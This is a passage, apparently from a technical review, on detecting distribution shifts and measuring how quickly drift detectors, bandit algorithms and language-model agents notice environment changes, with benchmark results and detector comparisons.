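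Hospitals can shorten the label delay by using an earlier outcome as a proxy for the final one. Dolin and colleagues give the example of readmission within 30 days instead of 90, which makes every label available 60 days sooner. The risk is that the earlier outcome can change when the final one doesn't. If a new treatment only postpones complications until the second month, the 30-day figures will improve even though patients do no better.

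In the Mississauga X-ray study, a detector found the change brought by COVID-19 without waiting for diagnoses. But that change barely affected the classifier's performance, so the study doesn't show how quickly such a detector would find a change that harms patients.

### Choosing a reaction

If an alarm comes on day 61, the lender has only about 110 labelled loans from the new regime, so a model retrained on the latest 1,000 would learn mostly from old conditions. Waiting for 1,000 labelled loans from the new regime would take until day 70, and 28 days of checks like the bank's would delay the new model until day 98.

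Meanwhile the lender can keep the old model, fall back on a simpler rule, let the model abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to staff, or have staff decide everything. Suppose the simple rule is wrong 15 percent of the time and staff 5 percent, and that the model's least certain 30 percent of cases contain half of its errors. Over the 37 days between the alarm and the new model, the lender handles 3,700 cases:

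| Reaction | Wrong decisions if the shift is real | Wrong decisions if the alarm is false | Cases for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 740 | 370 | 0 |
| Use the simple rule | 555 | 555 | 0 |
| Abstain on uncertain cases | 426 | 241 | 1,110 |
| Let staff decide everything | 185 | 185 | 3,700 |

The simple rule prevents 185 errors if the shift is real and causes 185 if it isn't, so with these numbers it reduces errors on average only if more than half of such alarms are correct. Abstaining does well whether or not the shift is real, but it depends on the model being less confident about difficult cases. After the factory closure, the model would be just as confident as before about borrowers who now default, so few of those cases would reach the staff.

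Retraining can also be the wrong repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* recommends ranking possible repairs by how much performance each would recover. If a broken data feed caused the alarm, fixing the feed may take an hour and restore all the lost performance, but a model retrained on the faulty data will fail again once the feed is fixed.

### Alarms that trigger action automatically

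A false alarm wastes some time if a person reads each alarm, but it can damage a system that was working well if alarms trigger repairs automatically. On a second insect stream in the experiments of Cerqueira and colleagues, the model scored 0.81 when it was never retrained and 0.70 when a detector monitoring its outputs triggered four retrainings.

Bandit algorithms make the loss from a delayed response easy to calculate. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options, such as advertisements, and receives a reward for each choice. Its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the option that is best at the time. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a change detector to an ordinary bandit algorithm. When the detector raises an alarm, the system erases everything the algorithm has learned and starts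 again.

The system also has to keep trying options that seem inferior, because otherwise it could not detect that one of them had improved. Detection is slow if it tries them rarely. For example, if it tries each option once every 200 rounds and the detector needs 20 observations after a change, detection takes about 4,000 rounds.

For many bandit algorithms, the regret in a stable environment grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, as C√T. If k false alarms split the run into equal parts, the total becomes

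(k + 1) × C√(T / (k + 1)) = √(k + 1) × C√T

One false alarm halfway through raises the regret by 41 percent, and nine evenly spaced false alarms more than triple it. Restarting after a real change requires the same relearning, but the change has already made the old knowledge much less useful.

The proof by Gerogiannis and colleagues assumes the largest possible loss in the rounds affected by a false alarm. To keep these losses from dominating the total, it requires the chance of a false alarm in each monitored series of rewards to be below 1/T, or 0.002 percent for a run of 50,000 rounds. Their experiments used a limit of 1/√T, about 0.45 percent, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them.

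They also tested whether faster detection reduces regret. One version concentrated on the options whose rewards seemed to be changing, instead of trying options in a fixed order. In runs of 50,000 rounds, this cut the average delay for detected changes from 1,624 to 1,030 rounds and raised the number detected from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3. But regret stayed almost the same, at 3,083 compared with 3,055. In runs of a million rounds, the delay fell from 7,482 to 3,288 and regret fell by 13 percent, probably because longer stable periods leave more time to benefit from an early restart.

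## Testing agents and language models

A bandit system with an added change detector raises an explicit alarm before it restarts, but most agents built on language models have no such output. When conditions change, they may carry on as before, fail, or switch to another method without comment, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as noticing.

### What counts as noticing

Singh and colleagues describe two attempts by GPT-5.4-mini at the same task, bundling log files into an archive and then extracting one. The experimenters had added a hidden setting that put "raw/" in front of every file name, so extracting the file by its usual name failed. In both attempts, the agent listed the archive's contents and saw the odd names. In one, it suspected an inherited setting, switched it off, rebuilt the archive and extracted the file. In the other, it recognised that the names were wrong but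 repeated the same command and gave up.

The transcript of the failed attempt shows that the agent noticed something, but its behaviour doesn't. Evaluators use three kinds of evidence, and each can be wrong in both directions:

| Evidence | What it can miss | What can be mistaken for noticing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a change | An agent that adapts without mentioning it | A guess, especially if the question suggests that something has changed |
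| The agent's behaviour changes | An agent that notices but doesn't know what to do, or whose usual method still works | Random variation in what it does |
| A reader finds signs of recognition in the transcript | Anything the agent doesn't write down | A vague remark, if the reader already knows what changed |

Some benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeds. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had five models collect keys on a grid and leave through a door. The conditions changed every 25 steps, and after 100 steps the agent's own actions became less reliable. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 48 percent of games on the smallest grid and 26 percent on the largest. These figures don't show whether the model noticed any of the changes. GPT-5 mini's successful games on the smallest grid lasted 23 steps on average, so many of them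 must have ended before the first scheduled change. The game also keeps a log for the agent, where a shift can be explicitly labeled "ENV SHIFT".

### Angry Birds trials

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used agents' explicit reports of change. In 2023, Gamage and colleagues followed its trial design in their version of Angry Birds, a game in which players fire birds from a slingshot at pigs. They combined eight changes with five kinds of physical task, such as making an object roll or fall onto a target. For each of the 40 combinations, an agent played 40 trials, each with 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 changed ones. The agent returned to its initial state before every trial, so it could not carry over what it had learned about a change.

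The trials came in two versions. In the informed version, the experimenters told the agent when the changed tasks began and measured only how well it handled them. In the uninformed version, the agent had to detect the change itself. All seven learning agents played only the informed version, so the study has no detection results for them. Three hand-written agents from Angry Birds competitions and one agent that shot at random played the uninformed version.

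The study also tested 47 human players. Their trials were shorter, with 1 to 4 normal tasks and 4 changed ones, and after every task they said whether they had noticed anything new. The table gives the share of trials in which the player or agent detected the change without an earlier false alarm, and the average delay in those trials, where 1 means detection on the first changed task. The agents' figures are averages over the eight changes.

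| Player | Correctly detected trials | Delay in tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.96 | 1.07 |
| Datalab | 0.45 | 8 |
| Eagle's Wing | 0.45 | 10 |
| Random agent | 0.28 | 15 |
| Pig Shooter | 0.15 | 5 |

Each agent's detector monitored only how often the agent passed its tasks. Random shots seldom pass any task, so many of the random agent's correct detections were probably alarms that happened to come after the switch. The random agent still scored 0.28, which beat Pig Shooter and makes the best agents' 0.45 less impressive. Gamage and colleagues also tried several detector settings and reported the best one for each agent, which somewhat inflates the agents' scores.

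The humans had other advantages in this comparison. The question after every task reminded them to look for changes, and they had far fewer normal tasks on which to raise a false alarm. At a 2 percent chance per task, false alarms would spoil about 5 percent of the human trials but 32 percent of the agents' trials. But this can't explain most of the difference in delay.

People took longer to notice changes that they could not see before acting. One change strengthened an upward stream of air without altering how it looked, another made the stream push down, and a third made round wooden objects magnetic. The average delays for these three changes were between 1.12 and 1.19 tasks, compared with 1.00 to 1.05 for the other five, most of which were visible at once. To learn that the air stream had changed, a player had to shoot through it and then tell a changed stream from a bad shot.

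The stronger air stream was hardest to detect in the simplest kind of task, where it required only a slight change of aim. Players did equally well there whether or not they reported a change, so some had apparently adapted without noticing it. When the slingshot moved to the other side of the screen, people reported the change in every trial, but Datalab's detector was right in only 27 percent because it counted passes and failures and had no information about the picture.

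### Hidden rules that change

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked language models about the rules of their environment before and after a change. Their October 2026 tests covered eight models, from Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, to the much newer GPT-6 Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash.

In one scenario, the agent plans production in a factory. It sees eight measurements for each work order and chooses one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order to other machines. A hidden rule based on only three of the measurements determines how good each action is. The agent handles 96 orders in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, it can invent up to 16 test orders and see how well every action would do on them.

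The rule changes without announcement after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. A different measurement replaces one of the three, and another reverses its effect. In the factory, for example, falling output calls for stronger action before the change and weaker action after it.

The agent isn't told whether or when this will happen, but its instructions include a warning that the rule may change and that a much worse score could be a sign of it. The test therefore measures how well a forewarned agent notices a change. Agents in ordinary use seldom get such a warning and may do worse.

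Just before the change and again at the end, the experimenters ask the agent which measurements matter and in which direction. They then remove the questions and answers from what the agent sees, so that the first round can't influence its later behaviour. The change recognition score is an F1 score, calculated by comparing the differences between the agent's two answers with the three true differences: one measurement that no longer matters, one that now does, and one that reverses. An agent that finds the first two but misses the reversal has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, which gives a score of 0.8.

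| Model | Change recognition | Episodes with identical answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 63.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8% | 29.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 33.3% |

This score measures whether the agent identifies what changed, which is harder than noticing that something did. An agent that notices the change but misidentifies every part of it gets zero. The last column doesn't measure noticing either. Llama-3.1-8B gave a different answer in two thirds of episodes and GPT-6 Luna in one third, yet Llama recognised less of the change. Many of Llama's new answers were probably guesses.

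Across all models, the agents identified 33.5 percent of the measurements that entered or left the rule but only 10.8 percent of the reversals, in which a measurement's effect changed direction. In one factory episode, GPT-6 Sol tested two orders that differed only in the output trend. The results showed that the trend's effect had reversed, but at the end GPT-6 Sol still reported the old direction.

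Wang and colleagues also ran the models on episodes in which the rule never changed. They scored accuracy from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones. Removing the change raised the score by an average of 6.2 points for the six models in the main comparison, or 5.3 points for all seven tested without the change. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points and GPT-6 Sol gained 0.6. But GPT-6 Sol tried 57 test orders per episode without the change and 99 with it, so the change may have increased its work more than it reduced its accuracy.

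An average over the whole episode also hides how accuracy changes over time. The six models that did clearly better than chance before the change lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Plotting accuracy by batch can show how long recovery takes, although only in steps of eight decisions.

A simple way for an agent to detect the change was to repeat an old test order. The results of a test order depend only on its measurements and the rule, so a different result means the rule has changed. Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated about 10 old test orders per episode after the change, while GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-12B repeated fewer than one on average. For most of the better models, change recognition was higher in episodes with more repeats. But when Wang and colleagues forced the models to run more tests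 of any kind, accuracy didn't improve.

### Broken assumptions in software tasks

The agents in the study by Singh and colleagues, from September 2026, work on a computer by typing commands. Their tasks range from sorting files to building a web service. The researchers' software, AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), creates a change as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times and has to succeed at least once.
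2. GPT-5.5 then examines the attempts and lists what they took for granted, for example that a certain folder accepts new files.
3. AGNI alters the environment so that one of these assumptions fails, perhaps by making the folder read-only. The instructions and the final tests stay the same.
4. It keeps the altered task only if the old solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once.
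5. It discards the task if any attempt cheated, or if one succeeded without adapting to the change.

These checks matter because an arbitrary change might make the task impossible or have no effect on the agent. They also seem to work for models other than GPT-5.5. In over 90 percent of runs, every model used the part of the environment that AGNI had altered.

The environment is changed before the run starts, so the agent never sees the old conditions. It has to notice that the conditions differ from what it expects, and the evaluator should measure how long this takes from the first output that reveals the difference.

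Singh and colleagues tested seven models, and the dated versions among them come from March to July 2026. On a set of 140 pairs of original and altered tasks, average success fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent:

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Altered runs in which the agent repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15.2% |
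| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 27.8% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 40.7% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28.1% |

On two other sets, the average fell from 63.6 to 37.6 percent and from 56.2 to 39.8 percent. The size of these falls depends on the tasks, which the researchers deliberately chose to cover a range of difficulty, so the figures don't show how much an ordinary software update would hurt performance. Results also depend on how much the model reasons before it acts. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5 percent at the lowest reasoning setting to 61.9 percent at the highest, while Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at its highest setting than at its default.

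Singh and colleagues tested how much of the fall in success came from not knowing about the change by adding a description of it to the instructions, without advice on what to do. This recovered an average of 71.7 percent of the lost success, ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 percent across models. With the average recovery, a model that falls from 84 to 53 percent success would return to about 75 percent.

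The description tells the agent both that something has changed and what it is, which saves it the work of finding the cause, so failure to notice can't be blamed for the full 71.7 percent of the problem. An evaluator could separate the two effects with a third version of the instructions that says only that something differs from the usual setup. An improvement with this hint would come mostly from noticing, and any further improvement with the full description would come from knowing the cause. The informed version of the Angry Birds trials gave agents this kind of hint by telling them when the change came but not what it was.

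The transcripts also show that noticing is only part of the problem. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read each altered run turn by turn and marked the stages that the agent reached:

- **Interacted:** a command touches the altered part of the environment.
- **Observed:** the output contains evidence of the change.
- **Recognised:** the agent treats this evidence as unexpected.
- **Diagnosed:** the agent identifies the cause well enough to respond to it.
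- **Revised:** a new approach gets past the obstacle.

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6 and 80.0 percent of runs. GPT-5.5 then diagnosed it in 78.5 percent of runs and revised its approach in 77.5 percent, while Grok-4.20 diagnosed it in only 55.3 percent and revised its approach in 47.1 percent. If recognition counts as detection, the two differed mainly in how they reacted. Part of the gap may come from their settings, since GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok-4.20 ran in a non-reasoning mode.

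Because the judge labels individual turns, its labels could also be used to measure delays. The number of turns from "observed" to "recognised" would be the detection delay, and the number from "recognised" to "revised" would be the reaction time. Singh and colleagues report only how many runs reached each stage.

The judge had information on what had changed and whether the run had succeeded. Its instructions required evidence from the agent's visible reasoning or commands for every label, so success alone was not enough. This information may still have influenced its labels in borderline cases. To check, an evaluator could have people who don't know the outcome label a sample of runs.

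### Card sorting and reward reversal

Psychologists have long used short games to test how quickly people abandon a rule that no longer works. The same games can measure how long a language model takes to notice a change, and they require only a few dozen short answers and no judge to score them.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. In each of 64 rounds, the player matches an item to one of four cards by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was correct. After eight correct matches in a row, the matching rule changes. Players know that it can change but not when.

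GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than 120 human players, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the humans. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would do.

The score closest to a detection delay is the number of perseverative errors, which are wrong matches that follow the old rule. The four better models made more of these than of other errors, while humans did the opposite. Nearly perfect play produces the models' pattern, so it doesn't mean they were slow to abandon the old rule. A player can't know about a change until the old rule fails, so it normally makes one perseverative error after each change. It then has to guess between the two other rules and is wrong half the time, which adds half an error of another kind on average.

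Good players also face more changes, because the rule changes only after eight correct matches in a row. A perfect player needs about 9.5 rounds per rule and gets through roughly six changes in 64 rounds. A player who never learns the first rule faces no changes, and so can't make a perseverative error. The evaluator should therefore divide the number of perseverative errors by the number of changes. A result near 1 means the player gives up the old rule after one error.

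*S1CogBench* (Hou, November 2026) avoids this problem by changing the rule on a fixed timetable. Hou tested small, fast models that return a choice without written reasoning, along with ordinary language models of similar size. Seven open models got between 25.2 and 32.1 percent of matches right, while random choices would get 25 percent. A model that has barely learned the old rule has little to unlearn, so these scores can't show how fast it notices a change.

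In a reward-reversal test, the player chooses repeatedly between two options. For example, option A might give a reward in 80 percent of rounds and option B in 20 percent, with the probabilities swapping after 40 rounds. The evaluator counts the rounds after the swap until the player settles on B. Unlike a wrong match in card sorting, one round without a reward is weak evidence of a change, because A failed in a fifth of rounds even before the swap. A player who switches after every failure will react quickly but will also switch many times when nothing has changed.

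Evaluators can compare a model's delay with the approximation ln γ / KL. KL is 0.83 here, so a player who accepts one needless switch per 100 rounds has to play A for about 4.6/0.83 ≈ 5.5 rounds after the swap. A model that takes 15 rounds is slow, and if a model takes only two, the evaluator should check how often it switches when nothing has changed.

Hou included a related game in which the rewards keep changing. The best of the seven open models, a small decision model called Nox, chose the better option in 69.0 percent of rounds, slightly more than the reference strategy's 68.8 percent. In card sorting, the same model scored 32.1 percent, far below the reference's 48.9 percent. Success in one of these games is therefore poor evidence of success in the other. Hou's score for the game with changing rewards is also a share of good choices, so an evaluator can't calculate a delay from it.

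### False alarms in unchanged environments

None of these studies gives a separate false alarm rate for a language model's reports of change, although some come closer than others:

| Study | What it shows about false alarms | What unchanged runs could add |
|---|---|---|
| Gamage and colleagues | An early alarm makes a trial fail, but so does a missed change | Alarms per normal task, as a separate figure |
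| Wang and colleagues | Nothing, because agents in unchanged episodes answered the questions only once | How often answers differ when the rule is the same |
| Singh and colleagues | Nothing, because the judge labelled only altered tasks | How often agents suspect a change in an ordinary environment |
| Li and colleagues | How often players leave a rule after at least five correct matches in a row | More rounds in which leaving the rule is a mistake |
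| Hou | Nothing direct, because the card-sorting score is accuracy | Needless switches between rules or options |
| Pezeshkpour and Hruschka | Nothing, because they scored only success, points and steps | A baseline for changes in behaviour |

In the card-sorting study, humans and models abandoned a working rule about equally often. But the rule changed after eight correct matches, so this error could show up only in the last three rounds under each rule, or about 20 of the 64 rounds. Keeping one rule for 200 rounds would measure the error rate much better.

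Wang and colleagues could get a false alarm rate by asking both rounds of questions in unchanged episodes, at the same points. Let h be the share of changed episodes in which the model's two answers differ, and f the share of unchanged ones. If a model that notices a change always alters its answer, and one that doesn't notice alters it as often as in unchanged episodes, the share of changes it notices is

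d = (h − f) / (1 − f)

For Llama-3.1-8B, h is 67 percent. The model would be noticing only about 18 percent of changes if f were 60 percent, but about 63 percent if f were 10 percent. Without the unchanged episodes, we can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

Singh and colleagues could get similar figures with almost no new runs, since their agents had already attempted the original tasks. The judge would read these runs with a description of a change that never took place, but without the result. If it marked 10 percent of them "recognised", a person would have to check whether the agents really had suspected a change or the judge had marked the runs wrongly. Agents can easily suspect a change that didn't happen. After a typing error, for example, an agent might blame the environment and alter settings that were fine.

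An evaluator can apply the same idea to almost any agent:

1. Prepare pairs of runs that are identical except that one contains a change.
2. At fixed points in both, copy the conversation so far and ask the copy how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that the environment has changed. Then delete the copy, so that the question can't alert the agent.
3. Use some of the unchanged runs to choose the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare, and check it on the rest.
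4. In the changed runs, count the first answer above this threshold after the onset as the alarm, and measure the delay.
5. Record separately when the agent changes its approach, which gives the reaction time.

The false alarm rate should be the share of unchanged runs with at least one alarm, because answers within a run depend on each other. If 100 unchanged runs produce no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Each model needs its own threshold, chosen so that all models have the same false alarm rate, because some models may give higher numbers whether or not the environment has changed.

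These checks become more important when developers train agents to expect changes. Singh and colleagues trained one copy of the small model Qwen3-8B on ordinary tasks and another on a mixture of ordinary and altered ones. The mixture raised success on new altered tasks from 11.1 to 29.5 percent, while success on original tasks went from 56.9 to 59.8 percent. The training evidently didn't cause many false alarms that ruined a task. It may still have made the agent stop more often to investigate problems that weren't there, which a success rate wouldn't show.

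## What comparisons of detectors have found

Researchers who compare detectors on data streams usually count false alarms, which most studies of agents don't. Their rankings still differ, partly because they score alarms in different ways and partly because a detector's results depend on the model whose errors it monitors.

### An early comparison of detectors as alarms

In 2022, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested whether detectors were reliable enough to warn operators. They compared five detectors that monitor errors with three that compare inputs, using artificial streams with one shift each. When the shifts were abrupt and conditions were ideal, ADWIN detected every shift in the right batch and raised no false alarms with any of the five classifiers it monitored, while DDM and EDDM missed every shift.

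ADWIN's alarms came much later when one class was twice as common as the other. The false positive rate of the error-based detectors rose as high as 1 when a gradual shift took 10,000 items or more. The team concluded that the detectors were "not fully reliable" as alarm systems.

Some of the alarms counted as false on gradual shifts were probably correct, though. An alarm counted as false only if it came before the batch in which the shift began, and the data before that point should be the same however long the transition lasts. But the streams came from MOA, which uses an S-shaped transition. With a width of 20,000 items, about 630 items from the new regime arrive before the official start.

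ADWIN's perfect score also came from an easy test. The classifiers stopped learning before the shift, so their errors stayed high afterwards, and each detector ran with its best settings. In the 2026 study by Cerqueira and colleagues, the model kept learning and the settings came from other datasets, and ADWIN's recall on abrupt shifts was only 0.40 to 0.55.

### Fourteen detectors on seven real datasets

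Cerqueira and colleagues injected four kinds of shift into real data and monitored a Hoeffding tree. They ranked the detectors by F1 on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so the best possible result is 1 and the worst is 14. The table shows eight of the detectors. ABCD monitors the model's errors, and ABCD(X) applies the same method to the inputs.

| Detector | Abrupt filtering | Abrupt permutation | Abrupt class prior | Abrupt label swap | Gradual, average of all four |
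|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| STEPD | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| ADWIN | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
| ABCD | 8.1 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| GMA | 9.0 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| DDM | 7.3 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| Page–Hinkley | 13.1 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| ABCD(X) | 12.7 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 10.6 |

SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent results with older ones, were the most consistent. ABCD(X) ranked first on all seven datasets for abrupt feature permutation but near the bottom for label swaps, which leave the inputs unchanged. More surprisingly, it almost never detected the other two shifts, which change the inputs by removing either items of one class or items with high values of one feature.

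A detector can rank well and still not be good enough to use. SEED ranked first on nearly every dataset for abrupt label swaps, but its average F1 on those swaps was 0.37. On gradual label swaps, more than three quarters of its alarms were false. Over 90 percent of GMA's alarms on gradual shifts were false, but it still had the third-best average rank because most of the other detectors missed so many shifts.

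Most detectors did worse on gradual shifts than on abrupt ones, even though the detection windows for gradual shifts were twice as long. On three artificial streams, however, nearly every detector scored higher on gradual shifts. SEED's F1 on SEA, for example, was 0.63 for gradual shifts and 0.46 for abrupt ones. The rule that credits alarms throughout the transition may have helped more on those streams.

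### Ten detectors on sixteen streams

In a comparison published in November 2026, Iovine and colleagues tested detectors at their default settings on real INSECTS streams and artificial ones. The detectors monitored a deliberately simple model that divides the inputs into a grid and predicts the most common recent label in each cell. Its nine configurations differed in how many items the model remembered and how fine the grid was.

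No detector led on every measure:

| Measure | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | ADWIN | |
| Few false alarms | Page–Hinkley, DDM | SEED, RDDM (a variant of DDM), ADWIN |
| Short delay | ADWIN, CUSUM, HDDM, SEED | Page–Hinkley, DDM |
| Similar scores in all nine configurations | SEED | DDM |

Iovine and colleagues also found gradual shifts harder to detect, and SEED did well on their composite score, M1. SEED's false alarms were moderate in the first study and frequent in the second, but the studies judged them differently. The first ranked SEED among 14 detectors, including GMA, which raises alarms almost constantly and was not in the second study. The first study also counted false alarms per item, while the second counted them per non-repeated alarm.

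The results for Page–Hinkley are harder to reconcile. In the first study it detected at most 9 percent of shifts in any category, and Cerqueira and colleagues suspect a fundamental weakness. In the second study its M1 was competitive. The base learner is the most likely explanation, because Page–Hinkley's results changed enormously when Cerqueira and colleagues replaced theirs. The length of the detection window may also have mattered, since a slow detector does better with a longer one. The choice of score can't fully explain the difference, because M1 includes the detection rate as a factor and would also be low for a detector that found almost nothing. Tuning alone can't explain it either, since Page–Hinkley also did poorly in the first study with its default settings.

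Neither study set all the detectors to the same false alarm rate, so a higher detection rate may only reflect a more sensitive setting. *What Changed?* did try this on a much smaller set of streams, by adjusting each detector until it raised no false alarms on unchanged data. ADWIN then missed 60 percent of the shifts in SEA, the same share as with its default settings.

### The effect of the base learner

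Cerqueira and colleagues tested 12 detectors with five base learners on label swaps in the Electricity data. Page–Hinkley had an F1 of 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree and ranked second to last. With OzaBoost, which combines many models, its F1 was 0.78 and it tied for second. HDDM-W ranked first with one learner and eighth with another. SEED and STEPD kept similar ranks across learners, but Page–Hinkley and HDDM-W did not, although Cerqueira and colleagues describe the ranking as "largely preserved". These results come from only one dataset, and that dataset is unusual because every item has the same label after the swap.

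Iovine and colleagues also included naive Bayes, a simple model that treats the features as independent, in their test of an ordinary and an adaptive Hoeffding tree. The table shows each detector's mean time ratio, where higher is better.

| Base learner | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 10.4 | 14.2 | 29.6 |
| Hoeffding tree | 8.8 | 40.4 | 1.1 |
| Adaptive tree | 7.2 | 22.9 | 14.4 |

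DDM is the best of the three detectors with naive Bayes and the worst with the Hoeffding tree. Yet it missed only 40 percent of shifts with the Hoeffding tree, compared with 70 percent with naive Bayes, and detected shifts after about 700 items instead of 2,700. Its ratio was much lower with the tree because the average gap between false alarms fell from about 238,000 items to 1,400. An evaluator who cared mostly about missed shifts would therefore conclude that DDM works better with the Hoeffding tree.

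A fast-learning model can also correct itself before a detector has enough evidence. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, studied this with an adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that keeps learning and replaces trees whose errors rise. They monitored its errors with a CUSUM that adds up errors above the normal rate, minus a small tolerance of 0.01 per item. If the error rate jumps by Δe, the sum reaches a threshold λ after about

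λ / (Δe − 0.01) items

With a threshold of 25, the CUSUM's sum takes about 78 items to reach the threshold after a jump of 33 percentage points and 51 items after a jump of 50. The forest usually recovered from the larger jump before the sum reached the threshold, so the CUSUM missed about 8 percent of shifts with a 33-point jump but 96 percent of those with a 50-point jump.

With a threshold of 50, the CUSUM found almost nothing at any size of shift. To confirm that the forest was responsible, Minato and colleagues replayed streams with a 33-point jump and prevented the forest from replacing trees. The CUSUM then found 49 of 100 shifts, up from none. Lowering the threshold to 8 solved the problem, but they warn that a threshold that low would cause far too many false alarms on noisy data.

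ADWIN avoids this problem because it compares averages. When it checked after every item, it missed fewer than 5 percent of shifts with jumps above 30 points. But River, a popular Python library, runs ADWIN's test only once every 32 items by default, and with that setting ADWIN missed more than half of the shifts with jumps above 35 points. A study that uses River's default can therefore underestimate how well ADWIN detects shifts.

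The forest's quick recovery may also explain why CUSUM and Page–Hinkley both had an F1 of 0 with this learner in the study by Cerqueira and colleagues. Older tests could easily miss the problem, because shifts in the SEA generator raise the error rate by at most about 21 percentage points, and Minato and colleagues found that the problem began at around 25.

### Accuracy as a substitute for detection scores

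Many researchers compare detectors without a list of known shifts. They let each detector trigger retraining and rank the detectors by the accuracy of the retrained models. Bifet (2017) objected in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* that a method can improve accuracy in such a test without detecting change at all. Komorniczak recounts that in Bifet's comparison, rebuilding the model at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than using any of the detectors.

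Bifet attributes this to dependence between neighbouring items. Labels in the Electricity data tend to repeat. A model that has just been reset has been trained on only the latest items, so it tends to predict the latest label and is often right. Frequent resets therefore improve accuracy even when nothing has changed.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, compared detectors with fixed schedules on 11 real streams. These are some of their accuracies for naive Bayes:

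| When the model starts again | Electricity | INSECTS, abrupt shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 76.3% | 53.6% |
| When DDM raises an alarm | 82.4% | 61.2% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| Every 60 items | 86.3% | 54.2% |

On Electricity, resetting the model on a fixed schedule, about 755 times, works better than using the detectors. If these resets counted as alarms, almost all would be false. On INSECTS, repeating the last label is right only 25 percent of the time, so constant resets mostly discard useful knowledge and the detectors do better.

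Here too, the result depended on the base learner. The fixed schedule beat DDM on 9 of the 11 streams with naive Bayes but on only 4 with a Hoeffding tree. Gower-Winter and colleagues also note that in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024), detectors that raised more alarms tended to produce more accurate models, up to a point.

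Accuracy figures from different papers are an even worse basis for comparing detectors. Haug and colleagues collected published results for the standard Hoeffding tree and found accuracies from 66.8 to 80.3 percent on the same Covertype data. A difference that large could easily hide any effect of the detector.

### How accuracy relates to missed shifts and false alarms

In May 2026, Komorniczak tested whether classifier accuracy is a good measure of detection quality, using random alarms instead of a real detector. The main experiment used 500 artificial streams of 100,000 items, each with between 3 and 25 abrupt shifts. Five kinds of classifier learned from the first 200 items and started again only after an alarm. Their accuracy was then compared with eight measures of detection quality.

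Accuracy was most closely related to the share of missed shifts. A model that never restarts after a shift keeps applying the old rule. But higher accuracy also went with more false alarms and with alarms further from any shift. Extra alarms at random times give the model more chances to restart soon after a shift, and the unnecessary restarts reduce its accuracy only slightly.

The result for false alarms needs caution because Komorniczak reports that both the false alarm rate and the mean time between false alarms rose with accuracy, but defines one as the inverse of the other. Their rank correlations with accuracy should therefore have opposite signs. This inconsistency doesn't affect the finding about distance. Real detectors raise more of their alarms after errors increase, so their accuracy may reflect detection quality better than it does when alarms are random.

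The relation also depended on the stream. In a comparison of seven generators, it nearly vanished for Sine and Agrawal, where shifts barely changed the classifier's accuracy, so a detector could miss every shift with little effect on its score. In a further experiment with 1,500 streams, longer detection delays were associated with higher accuracy more often for gradual and incremental shifts than for abrupt ones. A model that restarts early in a slow transition learns mostly from the old regime, so later detection can improve accuracy.

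The detection measures can't replace one another either. When Komorniczak compared 20,000 pairs of randomly generated lists, one of shifts and one of alarms, the correlations between the eight measures reached only about 0.5.

### When accuracy is the right measure

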